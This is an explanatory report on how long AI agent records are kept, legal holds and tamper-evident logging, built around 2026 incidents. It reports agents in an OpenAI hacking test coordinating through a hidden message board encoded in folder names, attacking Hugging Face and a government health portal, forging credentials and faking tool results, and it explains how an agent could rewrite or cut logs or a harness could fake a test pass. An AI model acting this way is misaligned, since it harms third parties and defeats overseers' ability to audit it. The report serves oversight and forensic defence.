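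### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes three kinds of duty. Its main duties fall on large developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report for each new frontier model. It may redact trade secrets and security details. If it does, it must keep the unredacted information for five years; otherwise, this rule sets no retention period.

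A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The report contains the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could complete it without any log entries. Most categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face would qualify.

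SB 53 doesn't make developers submit to outside audits. They have to describe how they use outside evaluators, which is a weaker duty.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours but, like California's law, has no general audit requirement. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have helped investigators more, because it required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Later amendments rebuilt the law largely on California's model and appear to have removed these requirements.

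Illinois' SB 315 appears to be the only one of the three that adds an independent audit. An audit can expose a developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework, and the prospect of an audit gives developers a reason to keep better records. But an auditor can review only the records the developer has kept. Neither California's law nor New York's requires a log of an agent's individual actions, so a developer could comply with both and still be unable to reconstruct a run.

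### A comparison from ordinary security

The US government has set much stricter record-keeping rules for its own computer systems. In 2020 attackers, whom the government linked to Russian intelligence, broke into several federal agencies through an update to SolarWinds, a widely used network-management product. Investigators found that many agencies lacked the logs to establish what had happened. In August 2021 the White House budget office responded with memorandum M-21-31, which lists the events that agencies should log, down to individual logins and commands. Agencies must keep most categories of logs for 12 months in storage that staff can search immediately, then for another 18 months in cheaper storage. They need to keep complete copies of network traffic, which are enormous, for only 72 hours.

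Thirty months is about thirty times the usual retention period for API traffic. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI companies, because an agency keeps logs of its own systems, while an AI provider's API logs contain its customers' words. It is fairer for internal training and testing, where the company is both operator and user.

The memorandum also shows that rules alone do not ensure adequate logging. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 20 of 23 agencies had not met the memorandum's logging requirements. Agencies cited reasons including a lack of staff and technical difficulties.

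### The New York Times order and the case for deletion

Logs of what people ask an AI system can contain medical worries, business plans and confessions. Whether to preserve or delete such records became an issue in a US copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, claiming that OpenAI had used its articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

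The order was a legal hold, an instruction to stop routine deletion of records that a lawsuit may need. It covered ordinary API traffic and chats on ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, including chats that users had deleted. It excluded the Enterprise and Edu plans and API customers with zero retention. OpenAI told users that it normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, and that the order did not change whether it trained on their data.

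The newspaper argued, plausibly, that someone who uses ChatGPT to read a paywalled article for free has a motive to delete the chat afterwards, so the deleted chats might have contained a disproportionate share of the evidence. Only OpenAI controlled those chats, and if it kept routinely deleting them, nobody could later test whether they differed from the chats that remained.

OpenAI replied that the order covered the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and forced the company to break a promise to them. It also objected to the engineering burden and a possible conflict with European privacy law. Several users tried and failed to join the case to protect their own chats. In June 2025, District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge to the order.

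In October 2025 Judge Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and to preserve data from certain accounts that the newspapers identified.

A dispute followed over who could read the surviving records. The newspapers wanted a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant results. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He found that limiting the sample's size, removing identifying details and restricting access by court order protected users well enough. The restriction on access probably provides much of that protection, because people often describe themselves in what they write, which makes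 removing names less effective for conversations than for most data.

The order came more than 16 months after the lawsuit began and protected only records that still existed. In US federal courts, a company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, even if no judge has ordered it to. After an agent causes serious harm, its operator should therefore suspend deletion at once. Suspending it only for the affected runs, accounts and dates would harm privacy far less than suspending it for every user.

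European law leads to a similar compromise. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as their purpose requires, but sets no specific time limit. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A company can justify keeping an agent's logs to investigate accidents, but it has to explain why it needs that much text for that long. This is harder to explain when the agent has read the emails of people who never agreed to use it.

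## How long should records be kept?

A record is useful only if it still exists when an investigation begins, so the right retention period depends mostly on the detection lag. This is the time between an action and the start of an investigation into it.

### A simple model

If a company deletes its records after a fixed period, the evidence survives only for incidents it detects within that period. Suppose it detects half of all incidents within 30 days and 80% within 90 days. Keeping records for 30 days would then lose the evidence for half of the incidents, and keeping them for 90 days would lose it for a fifth.

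This assumes a legal hold takes effect on the day of detection. If the hold comes h days later, the share falls to F(T − h). The lag also has to start at the oldest record the investigator needs, which may be weeks older than the harm.

Keeping records for one more day is worthwhile as long as

λ × V × f(T) > c

where λ is the number of incidents per year, V is the value of having the evidence for one of them, f(T) is the share of incidents whose lag falls on that extra day, and c is the yearly cost of holding another day's records, including the risk to privacy. Nobody knows these numbers precisely. But the formula does explain why an agent that can change live servers needs a longer window than one that drafts emails: V is much larger.

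### Detection lags in 2026

Six cases from 2026 give a rough idea of F. Each of the last three columns of the table is for one retention window, and shows whether a record from the day of the action would have survived until the developer found the incident.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | Lag in days | 30-day window | 90-day window | 180-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
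| Attack on Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | 7–12 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| First note on the agents' message board at OpenAI | 12 May | July, by the 20th | At most 69 | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | At most 54 | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that an OpenAI agent found online | 26 June | September | 67–96 | Lost | Unclear | Kept |
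| Earliest of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July | April | 24 July | 85–114 | Lost | Unclear | Kept |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | 182–242 | Lost | Lost | Lost |

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the Medicare dates, in Australian time, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) gives the wallet dates. A 30-day window would have been too short for the Medicare case because OpenAI found the breach in a review of past runs that appears to have followed the Hugging Face attack, and 20 July was already 31 days after the breach. Anthropic gives only the month for its earliest incidents, so a 90-day window would have been long enough only if they happened on or after 25 April.

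A 30-day retention window, the usual period for API traffic, would have kept the records in one of six cases. A 90-day window would have kept them in three to five cases, and a 180-day window in five.

How long it took to detect the message board depends on what counts as detection. An internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board around 26 May, two weeks after the first note. Incident responders came across it on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance until July. The board also had a forerunner, a file that agents wrote to the same software store on 20 April. It was the first such write that OpenAI has confirmed. That was 91 days before 20 July, so a log with a 90-day window would have lost the entry one day before that date.

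When a developer is slow to notify the victim of an incident, the victim's logs can also be deleted before the victim knows to save them. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. The agency's security team read the email a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, when the breach was 88 days old. If the portal kept logs for 90 days, the agency would have had two days left to save them. The Australian government wants to know why its own systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and it would need those logs to find out.

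The true lags are probably longer than those in the table, because the table omits incidents that nobody has found, which have an infinite lag in the model. If there is one undiscovered incident for each of the six in the table, a 180-day window covers five incidents out of twelve. Undiscovered incidents may well exist, since security researchers at Transluce, an AI research firm, were the first to report that OpenAI's agents had targeted US government websites, according to The Indian Express' *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs*.

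How long records are kept also affects which incidents are found. Developers found several of these incidents by searching old transcripts, which works only while the transcripts exist. A company that deletes everything after 30 days will rarely discover an incident older than that, and may wrongly conclude that 30 days is enough. All six incidents also happened in 2026, so none of them can have taken two years to find.

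Better monitoring could shorten detection lags. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying behavior. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI made that estimate after learning what the attack looked like, and unfamiliar misbehavior could still take months to find. Keeping full transcripts for at least 180 days seems sensible for internal training and test runs, where the privacy objection is weakest.

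### Keeping less detail for longer

A company can keep different kinds of records for different lengths of time, an arrangement engineers call tiered storage. It makes sense to delete full transcripts first, because they take up the most space and contain the most private information. A structured record of each tool call, with fields such as the agent, command, result and time, is much smaller, and a hash is smaller still.

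| Tier | Example period | What it can still prove | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | 180 days | What the agent read and did, and what reason it gave | Anything the harness didn't record |
| Structured action records | 3 years | Which agent acted, when, on which system, with which credential, and with what result | Why the agent acted, or most of what it had read |
| Hashes of transcripts | 10 years | Whether a copy that somebody produces matches the original | What the transcript contained, if no copy survives |

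With these retention periods, the full transcripts of Anthropic's January incident might have been deleted by the time Anthropic discovered the incident in August. The structured records would still have contained the agent's commands and the addresses it contacted. Anthropic could have worked out from them which organisation to warn, but not whether the model had realised that its target was real.

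The middle tier is only useful if the company keeps the right details. In July, OpenAI's agents sent one another messages by creating folders in the software store and writing the text in the folder names. A structured record would preserve these messages if it included the complete command, but not if it shortened the command to "created a folder". Nobody designing the log beforehand would have guessed that folder names mattered, so the safest rule is to store commands word for word and remove only passwords and similar secrets.

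In a hypothetical example of storage needs, a company makes a million runs a day. Each run's transcript takes up 2 megabytes, its structured records 20 kilobytes, and a hash with its label 100 bytes.

- Full transcripts for 180 days: 2 terabytes a day × 180 = 360 terabytes.
- Structured records for three years: 20 gigabytes a day × 1,095 = about 22 terabytes.
- Hashes for ten years: 0.1 gigabytes a day × 3,650 = about 0.4 terabytes.

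The total is about 382 terabytes. Keeping full transcripts for three years would take 2,190 terabytes, nearly six times as much. At $20 per terabyte per month, the tiers would cost the company about $7,600 a month and the full archive $43,800.

Real archives can be this large or larger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of "petabytes of agent activity logs", and a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes. But reading the records can cost far more than storing them. METR estimates that its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of API credits, which would pay for the tiers in this example for more than four years. Storage costs are therefore a weak reason for a large AI developer to delete internal transcripts after a month, and privacy and the risk of theft are better reasons.

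### Keeping a random share

If the company in the example keeps a few full transcripts after 180 days instead of deleting them all, a good choice is to keep those of every run that a monitor has flagged, plus a random share of the rest. If the monitor flags 0.5% of runs and the company keeps 2% of the others until the end of the third year, it needs about 46 extra terabytes.

The flagged runs are the most likely to matter, but they reveal little about what the monitor misses. Auditors can estimate that from the unflagged runs kept at random. Each one represents 50, so if auditors later find three bad runs among them, they can estimate that there were about 150 among all unflagged runs, though with so few cases the estimate is very uncertain.

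Keeping a random share of runs does little to protect the evidence of any particular incident. If a company keeps each unflagged run with probability p, the chance that at least one of an incident's k runs survives is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 2%, that chance is 2% for an incident with a single run and about 8% for one with four runs, as in one of Anthropic's incidents. Some transcripts from the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would almost certainly survive, but the expected number is only 14, so investigators would see only scattered parts of the exchanges among hundreds of agents. Where agents can influence one another, it is better to pick whole batches of runs at random and keep every transcript in them, even though fewer independent picks make the estimates less precise.

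The company also has to decide when to choose which runs to record. If it chooses before the agent has done anything, the system only has to record the chosen runs, and nothing the agent does can affect the choice. However, if one of the other runs goes wrong, there is no transcript. An agent that could find out whether it was being recorded might also behave differently.

If the company waits until a run ends to decide whether to keep its records, it can take the outcome into account and keep runs that triggered an alarm, crashed or went on unusually long. It has to record every run until then, and a run that crashes may never reach the step where the system decides whether to keep it. A run can also look harmless when it ends. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach almost eight weeks afterwards, so a system that made this decision within an hour would most likely have treated the run as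 ordinary.

The two approaches work well together. The system draws a random number at the start of each run and stores it where the agent can't reach it. It keeps the full transcript of every run for 180 days, then keeps only those selected by the random number or flagged by anyone by then.

### When to stop deletion

Waiting for an official request before stopping routine deletion is risky. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported in late August that several state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, and that Alabama's attorney general had sent a subpoena that week. Under a 30-day retention limit, the records of the attack would have expired between 7 and 12 August, so a company that waited for the subpoena would have had none to hand over.

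Records can expire before even the company itself confirms an incident. When responders found the message board on 27 June, on-call staff decided the test could continue. With a 30-day retention window, a legal hold that day would have saved records from 28 May onwards, but not the first note, from 12 May. A hold on 26 May, when the internal team first noticed the board, would have saved the note too.

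If a hold is expensive or hard to undo, staff will hesitate to impose one when the evidence is weak. A company could therefore let any responder impose a narrow hold that covers the suspect runs, other runs that used the same credentials or services, and the logs of those services. The hold could lapse after 60 days unless somebody renews it. It should also cover files that would disappear for reasons other than the retention schedule, such as those in a container about to expire. The responder should also ask outside companies with relevant records to suspend deletion.

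Aviation has dealt with the same problem on a shorter timescale. Many airliners carried cockpit voice recorders that kept only the last two hours of sound, so after an incident somebody had to cut the recorder's power in time. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The aircraft landed safely, but nobody stopped the recorder in time, and it recorded over the crew's conversation during the emergency. That May, Congress passed a law requiring 25-hour recorders, which Europe already required on new large aircraft. The longer window matters most when people are busy or don't yet realise they will need the recording, as is usual after an AI incident.

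### Stopping an incident without destroying the evidence

A legal hold stops scheduled deletion, but responders can still destroy evidence when they try to end an attack. The quickest way to clean a compromised machine is to reimage it, replacing everything on its disk with a fresh copy of the system. This removes the attacker's programs and the traces they left.

On 5 July, after finding that agents had taken over the software store, OpenAI took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running by the next morning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the message board as "wiped and rebuilt", but investigators could still study its old contents because OpenAI had kept the original storage.

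The second response, on 19 and 20 July, was more urgent because agents had gained full control of a host machine and could create new administrator credentials for themselves. OpenAI reimaged the machines it knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the surrounding cluster, database and storage. Its technical report doesn't mention copies of those machines' disks, though responders may have made some. If they didn't, they lost anything the agents had left only on those disks, such as background programs and their output.

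Responders have good reason to act fast while agents are still active, but they can often do so without destroying evidence. They can first cut a machine's network connections, which stops most of the harm, then copy its memory and disk, and only then reimage it. They should copy memory before disk because its contents vanish when the machine loses power. On rented cloud machines, starting a disk copy can take only a few minutes. If the agent might still escape or do damage during the copying, responders should shut the machine down and accept losing any memory they haven't copied.

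Responders also need to move evidence out of the agents' reach. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found a stolen signing key and code for forging credentials with it. Earlier agents had left both in a part of the software store that anyone in the research environment could read. The new agents used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI was more careful with files that its agents had stored in an account at another company. It arranged to preserve the files and then remove them from public view. It also moved the copies of the research model from their original locations into restricted storage.

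## How can a reader tell whether a record has been altered or cut?

Saving a record in time doesn't help much if somebody has already changed it. Most methods for detecting changes rely on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data.

### From a single hash to a chain

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any length into 32 bytes. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. If an investigator has a hash of a log entry made on the day the harness wrote the entry, they can hash today's copy and check whether the two hashes match.

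Separate hashes don't reveal missing entries, however. If somebody deletes entry 5 along with its hash, all the others still match. A hash chain solves this by including the previous hash in each new one:

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the text of entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Suppose entry 5 records that an agent deleted a file, and somebody changes the file's name in that entry. The hash of entry 5 no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Removing entry 5 or swapping it with entry 6 also causes a mismatch.

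The newest entry is less secure because no later hash depends on it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. With a hash chain alone, their software detected the change at nine positions and missed it at the last entry. That entry often records whether a run passed or failed (*Bounded Loops*, 2026), so it may be the one somebody most wants to change. Cutting a longer stretch from the end is just as hard to notice, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain (*BioFirewall*, 2026).

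A hash chain also doesn't protect against someone who can rewrite the whole log, because they can change entry 5 and recalculate every later hash.

### Keys that an intruder cannot recover

One remedy is a keyed hash, which only someone with a secret key can calculate. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of a keyed hash chain for AI agent logs. The software detected the tampering in all 500 trials, 100 for each of five kinds of tampering. But the simulated attacker didn't have the key, and a real agent that takes over the logging machine may find the key there.

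In 1998 the cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a way to limit the damage by changing the key after every entry. The logging machine starts with a secret key, A₀, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. After each entry, the logging machine replaces its key with a hash of that key and erases the old one:

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

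Anyone with one key can calculate the next key but not the previous one. An agent that takes over the machine just after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501, so it can't produce valid keyed hashes for altered versions of earlier entries. The trusted machine can calculate every key from A₀ and check all the hashes.

The agent could still delete entries 490 to 500, but it couldn't replace them or add the closing entry that marks a properly finished log, because both require the erased keys. An investigator would find a log that stops without a closing entry, though a crash could leave the same trace.

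Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that their method can't prevent log entries from being deleted. Preventing that requires something like a write-once disc or a paper printout. The method also can't protect entries written after an intruder takes over the machine, since the intruder then controls what it writes.

Anyone who holds A₀ could forge the entire log, so if an AI developer runs both machines, the method protects against tampering by its agents but not by the developer. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) lets outsiders check entries without holding a key that would let them forge any. A developer that controls the signing from the start could still sign a second, false version of the log.

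### Checking one entry without reading the whole log

To check one entry in a hash chain against the latest hash, an auditor needs every entry in between. This is slow for a large log and exposes many entries the auditor doesn't need to see. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. It combines the hashes of entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, is left. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted such trees to logs that keep growing.

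A reader can work through an eight-entry log by hand if a toy rule replaces SHA-256. To combine two hashes, the rule multiplies the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adds the results and keeps the last two digits.

| Level | Hashes, with the entries they cover |
|---|---|
| Single entries | 14 (1), 53 (2), 37 (3), 81 (4), 26 (5), 91 (6), 63 (7), 48 (8) |
| Pairs | 13 (1–2), 78 (3–4), 15 (5–6), 25 (7–8) |
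| Fours | 85 (1–4), 20 (5–8) |
| Root | 95 (1–8) |

Suppose an auditor noted the root, 95, last month and now wants proof that entry 3 was in the log. The operator hands over the text of entry 3 and three hashes: 81, 13 and 20. This is an inclusion proof, and the auditor checks it as follows:

1. Hash the text of entry 3, which gives 37.
2. Combine 37 with 81, the hash of entry 4: 111 + 567 = 678, so 78.
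3. Combine 13, the hash of entries 1–2, with 78: 39 + 546 = 585, so 85.
4. Combine 85 with 20, the hash of entries 5–8: 255 + 140 = 395, so 95.

The result matches the noted root, so the entry is genuine. Now suppose the operator has edited entry 3 and its text hashes to 42. The same steps give 93, then 90, then 10. The auditor can detect the edit only by comparing 10 with the noted root, 95. If the auditor had no earlier root and accepted a new one from the operator, the check would pass.

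With two-digit hashes, the operator could easily find false neighbours that bring the result back to 95. With SHA-256 this is not practically possible.

The edit doesn't affect proofs for the other half of the tree. The operator can keep the old hash of entries 1–4 and use it to prove that entry 6 is genuine, so an auditor who checks only entry 6 won't notice the edit. This is one reason for auditors to choose their sample only after the operator has committed to a root.

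Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Crosby and Wallach tested a log of 80 million events and needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was in it, whereas a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since the auditor's last visit. Suppose the auditor noted a root of 85 when the log had four entries. The operator now supplies 20, the hash of entries 5–8, and the auditor combines it with 85 to get the current root, 95. The first four entries must therefore be unchanged. After the edit to entry 3, the operator would need a hash that combines with 85 to give the new root, 10, and could not find one if the log used a real hash function. If the older log had ended at a less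 convenient point, such as after entry 5, the proof would need a few more hashes.

Certificate Transparency uses these proofs in its public logs of the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. The owner of a website can search the logs for certificates issued in the site's name without permission. The system now protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which proposes the same kind of log for the actions of AI agents.

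### Why an outsider must hold the latest hash

All of these checks depend on a root or final hash that the auditor has reason to trust. If the operator supplies the log and the root together, the auditor learns only that they match. The operator could have changed an entry and rebuilt the tree, or cut off the end and presented an older root. It could also keep two versions of the log with the same beginning and show one to its customer and the other to a regulator. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that chains and trees alone revealed none of these double versions, but comparing the roots with copies published elsewhere revealed all of them.

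The outside party needs only the root, the number of entries and the time it received them, which reveal nothing about what the entries contain. If a developer gives the outside party the root 95 for eight entries at 15:00, the developer can't later pass off a seven-entry log as complete.

A developer might also give different roots to different outsiders, so the outsiders need to compare the roots they receive. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors exchange roots or that the operator publish them, for example in a newspaper. Schneier and Kelsey note that separate machines can also record one another's latest hashes in their own logs. Anyone who wanted to rewrite one log would then have to alter several.

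Some witnesses provide much stronger evidence than others. A hash that remains only in the operator's own terminal is weak evidence, as *Bounded Loops* notes, while a countersignature from a service that the agent can't reach is strong. Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a time-stamping service can be used between two organisations that already agree on a third party. They reserve public blockchains, shared ledgers that no single organisation controls, for disputes where the parties have not agreed on whom to trust. At the prices they assumed, recording one root for every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary Ethereum network and almost $6,900 on the main one.

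Most AI developers could probably send each root to an outside auditor and a time-stamping service instead of using a blockchain. Someone would still have to check that each root arrives on time, because an operator that wants to rewrite recent entries can delay sending the next one.

If the last root was lodged at 14:00 and an agent takes over the logging machine at 14:40, it can rewrite the 40 minutes of entries in between without contradicting any lodged root. Changing the key after every entry would protect those entries from the agent, so both methods are worth using.

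### False and missing entries

None of these methods can show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. METR found faked tool results in about 7% of the transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face. A hash chain over those transcripts would still have verified, because the faked results were there from the start.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, an AI coding tool, and then made the tool write false records. In 14 runs the tool left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, so it did not reveal either kind of change.

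They also found unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, replies were missing from 19 of 28 runs with one model.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for an independent check. Dai and colleagues gave AI models 115 altered records and their 115 originals, one record at a time. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

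A missing entry can leave no trace in the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval, and logs them. In the other, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so a reader can't tell from the log which history occurred. Signatures and outside witnesses don't help, because they cover only the entries the operator submitted.

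Some claims are much easier to disprove than to prove. If a company claims that a person approves every email, an auditor can refute the claim by finding one email in a reliable record that has no approval in a complete list of approvals. To support the claim, the auditor needs a record in which any unapproved email would have appeared.

### Comparing the log with a second record

A record used to check an agent's log has to come from something that the agent and its harness can't alter. In a teaching example, Zhao describes a signed agent log that verifies correctly and contains three emails, while the company's mail gateway recorded four. Comparing them reveals the extra email but not necessarily who sent it, since a person may have used the same account.

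Dai and colleagues built a second record, which they call a ledger, outside the harness. One part records everything that passes between the harness and the model, and the other records which programs started and which files changed. An entry found only in the ledger points to a possible omission from the harness's log, and one found only in the log may be false. Comparing the two exposed all 28 false records that the hash chain had accepted.

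The best evidence for the comparison comes from 84 later runs, for which the rules were fixed in advance. The comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. It also reported problems in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, all of them real omissions by SWE-agent. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but it is less convincing because some of the exceptions to the rules were written after the logs had been seen. Under the original exceptions, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs.

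They also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would escape notice. It succeeded 35 times by repeating genuine sentences from the log. After a one-line correction to the rules, it failed in all 50 further attempts.

The ledger needs both its record of model traffic and its record of programs. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the record of model traffic contained the same falsehood as the log. The record of programs contained the test's true exit code, a number that shows success or failure, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed. A record of model traffic would probably have missed the falsified tool results in the Hugging Face case too. To catch them, an investigator would need records from the host machine or from the system the agent was acting on.

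The experiments used tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, but real agents can run for days. The experiments also assumed that the company running the ledger was honest. If the model provider keeps copies, they can help test that assumption. In the 84 runs, all 708 stored model calls matched the ledger exactly.

Few developers can rely on their existing tools to show whether a record has been altered or cut. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Developers should therefore keep logs outside the agent's environment, under credentials the agent can't obtain, and compare them regularly with an independent record. Zhao recommends naming an independent source for each kind of consequential action, such as the mail gateway for emails. For deleted files, the source could be the storage service.

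### Overhead and assumed adversaries

A tamper-evident log adds little delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for their full system, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. At the median rate, logging 10,000 tool calls would take about half a second and produce 5 megabytes. About one event in a hundred takes some 30 milliseconds because the system completes a batch and signs its root, but it could do this in the background. Most of their test data were synthetic. On 38 events from real coding runs, the extra delay was about 14 microseconds.

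An independent ledger requires more storage. The one that Dai and colleagues built needs at least 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checks. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their entire log at every step. The extra storage is still affordable compared with the cost of running the models.

The designs differ more in the attacker they guard against. *aiAuthZ* (2026), for example, puts the log on a separate machine from the agent, and *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of a whole run with a signature and a timestamp from an outside source.

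| Design | Adversary it can expose | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* | Someone who can edit the log but lacks the key | An intruder steals the key |
| *BioFirewall* | Someone without administrator rights | The administrator rewrites the log, unless an outsider holds the latest hash |
| *aiAuthZ* | An agent or user who edits or deletes entries | An administrator rewrites the log, unless an outsider holds the latest hash |
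| Bindschaedler and colleagues | An intruder who takes over the agent's machine and changes earlier entries | The intruder writes false new entries, or an action bypasses the recorder |
| Dai and colleagues | A harness that writes false or incomplete records | A dishonest operator rewrites the ledger |

A detection rate of 100% therefore means little without a description of the attacker it was measured against. If the hash function is sound and the attacker lacks the key, mathematics already guarantees detection, and a test mostly confirms that the programmers made no mistakes.

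### Deleting content and keeping the proof

Privacy rules may require a company to delete text that a tamper-evident log is supposed to preserve. If the log's hash chain covers the full text, deleting any of it breaks the chain. The usual solution is to store the text separately and put only its hash in the log entry. The company can then delete the text, and anyone can still verify that the entry existed and its position in the log.

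In *aiAuthZ*, the system erases the encrypted text when the retention period ends, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry recording the redaction. The redacted entry still shows the system's decision and its outcome. An investigator can also see that the deletion was recorded, which is much less suspicious than an unexplained gap.

Encryption also helps with copies on old backups, because destroying the key makes all of them unreadable at once. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so a company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. But the system derives these keys from a key shared by the whole batch. To erase one event for good, the company must destroy the batch key too, after arranging another way to keep the events it wants. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this would satisfy the GDPR.

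A hash can reveal short or predictable text. If an entry contains only a phone number, somebody could hash every possible phone number until one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and deleting the random number when it deletes the text. But then nobody can check a surviving copy of the text without the random number. A company that keeps hashes for years to verify such copies should therefore give the random number to anyone entitled to keep a copy.

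An auditor may also want proof that the company deleted only what it was allowed to delete. Crosby and Wallach provide this by labelling the entries in a Merkle tree. Suppose the company must keep entries 3 and 6 of the eight-entry log. Each gets a "keep" label, and so does every hash above it in the tree. The company can delete entries 1 and 2 and retain only their combined hash, whose missing label proves that neither had to be kept. The labels are hashed too, so if the company deleted entry 3 and removed the label, the root would no longer match.

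This works only if the entries were labeled correctly when they were logged. An agent that could label its own entries might mark the incriminating ones as safe to delete, so the labels should come from software outside its control.

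## How was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face reconstructed?

Three groups, each with different records, investigated the attack: Hugging Face, OpenAI, and METR working with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their accounts agree on the outline of events but differ on some important points, including why the agents attacked.

### The attack

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart from one another and off the internet. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents given impossible tasks often looked for ways to cheat. By METR's count, starting on 8 July, about 1,200 agents found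 one another on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's software store, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find material about the test. They got into its production systems on 11 July and took credentials and internal data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were involved.

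### What each group had to work with

| Investigator | Main records | Period covered | Weakest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs from an outside sandbox that the agents used, and its own platform logs | 9 to 13 July | How many agents there were, and why they acted |
| OpenAI | Security alerts, infrastructure logs, preserved files and transcripts | Spring to late July | What happened inside Hugging Face's systems |
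| METR and Redwood | A copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, all supplied by OpenAI | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July | Anything outside the agreed dates and questions |

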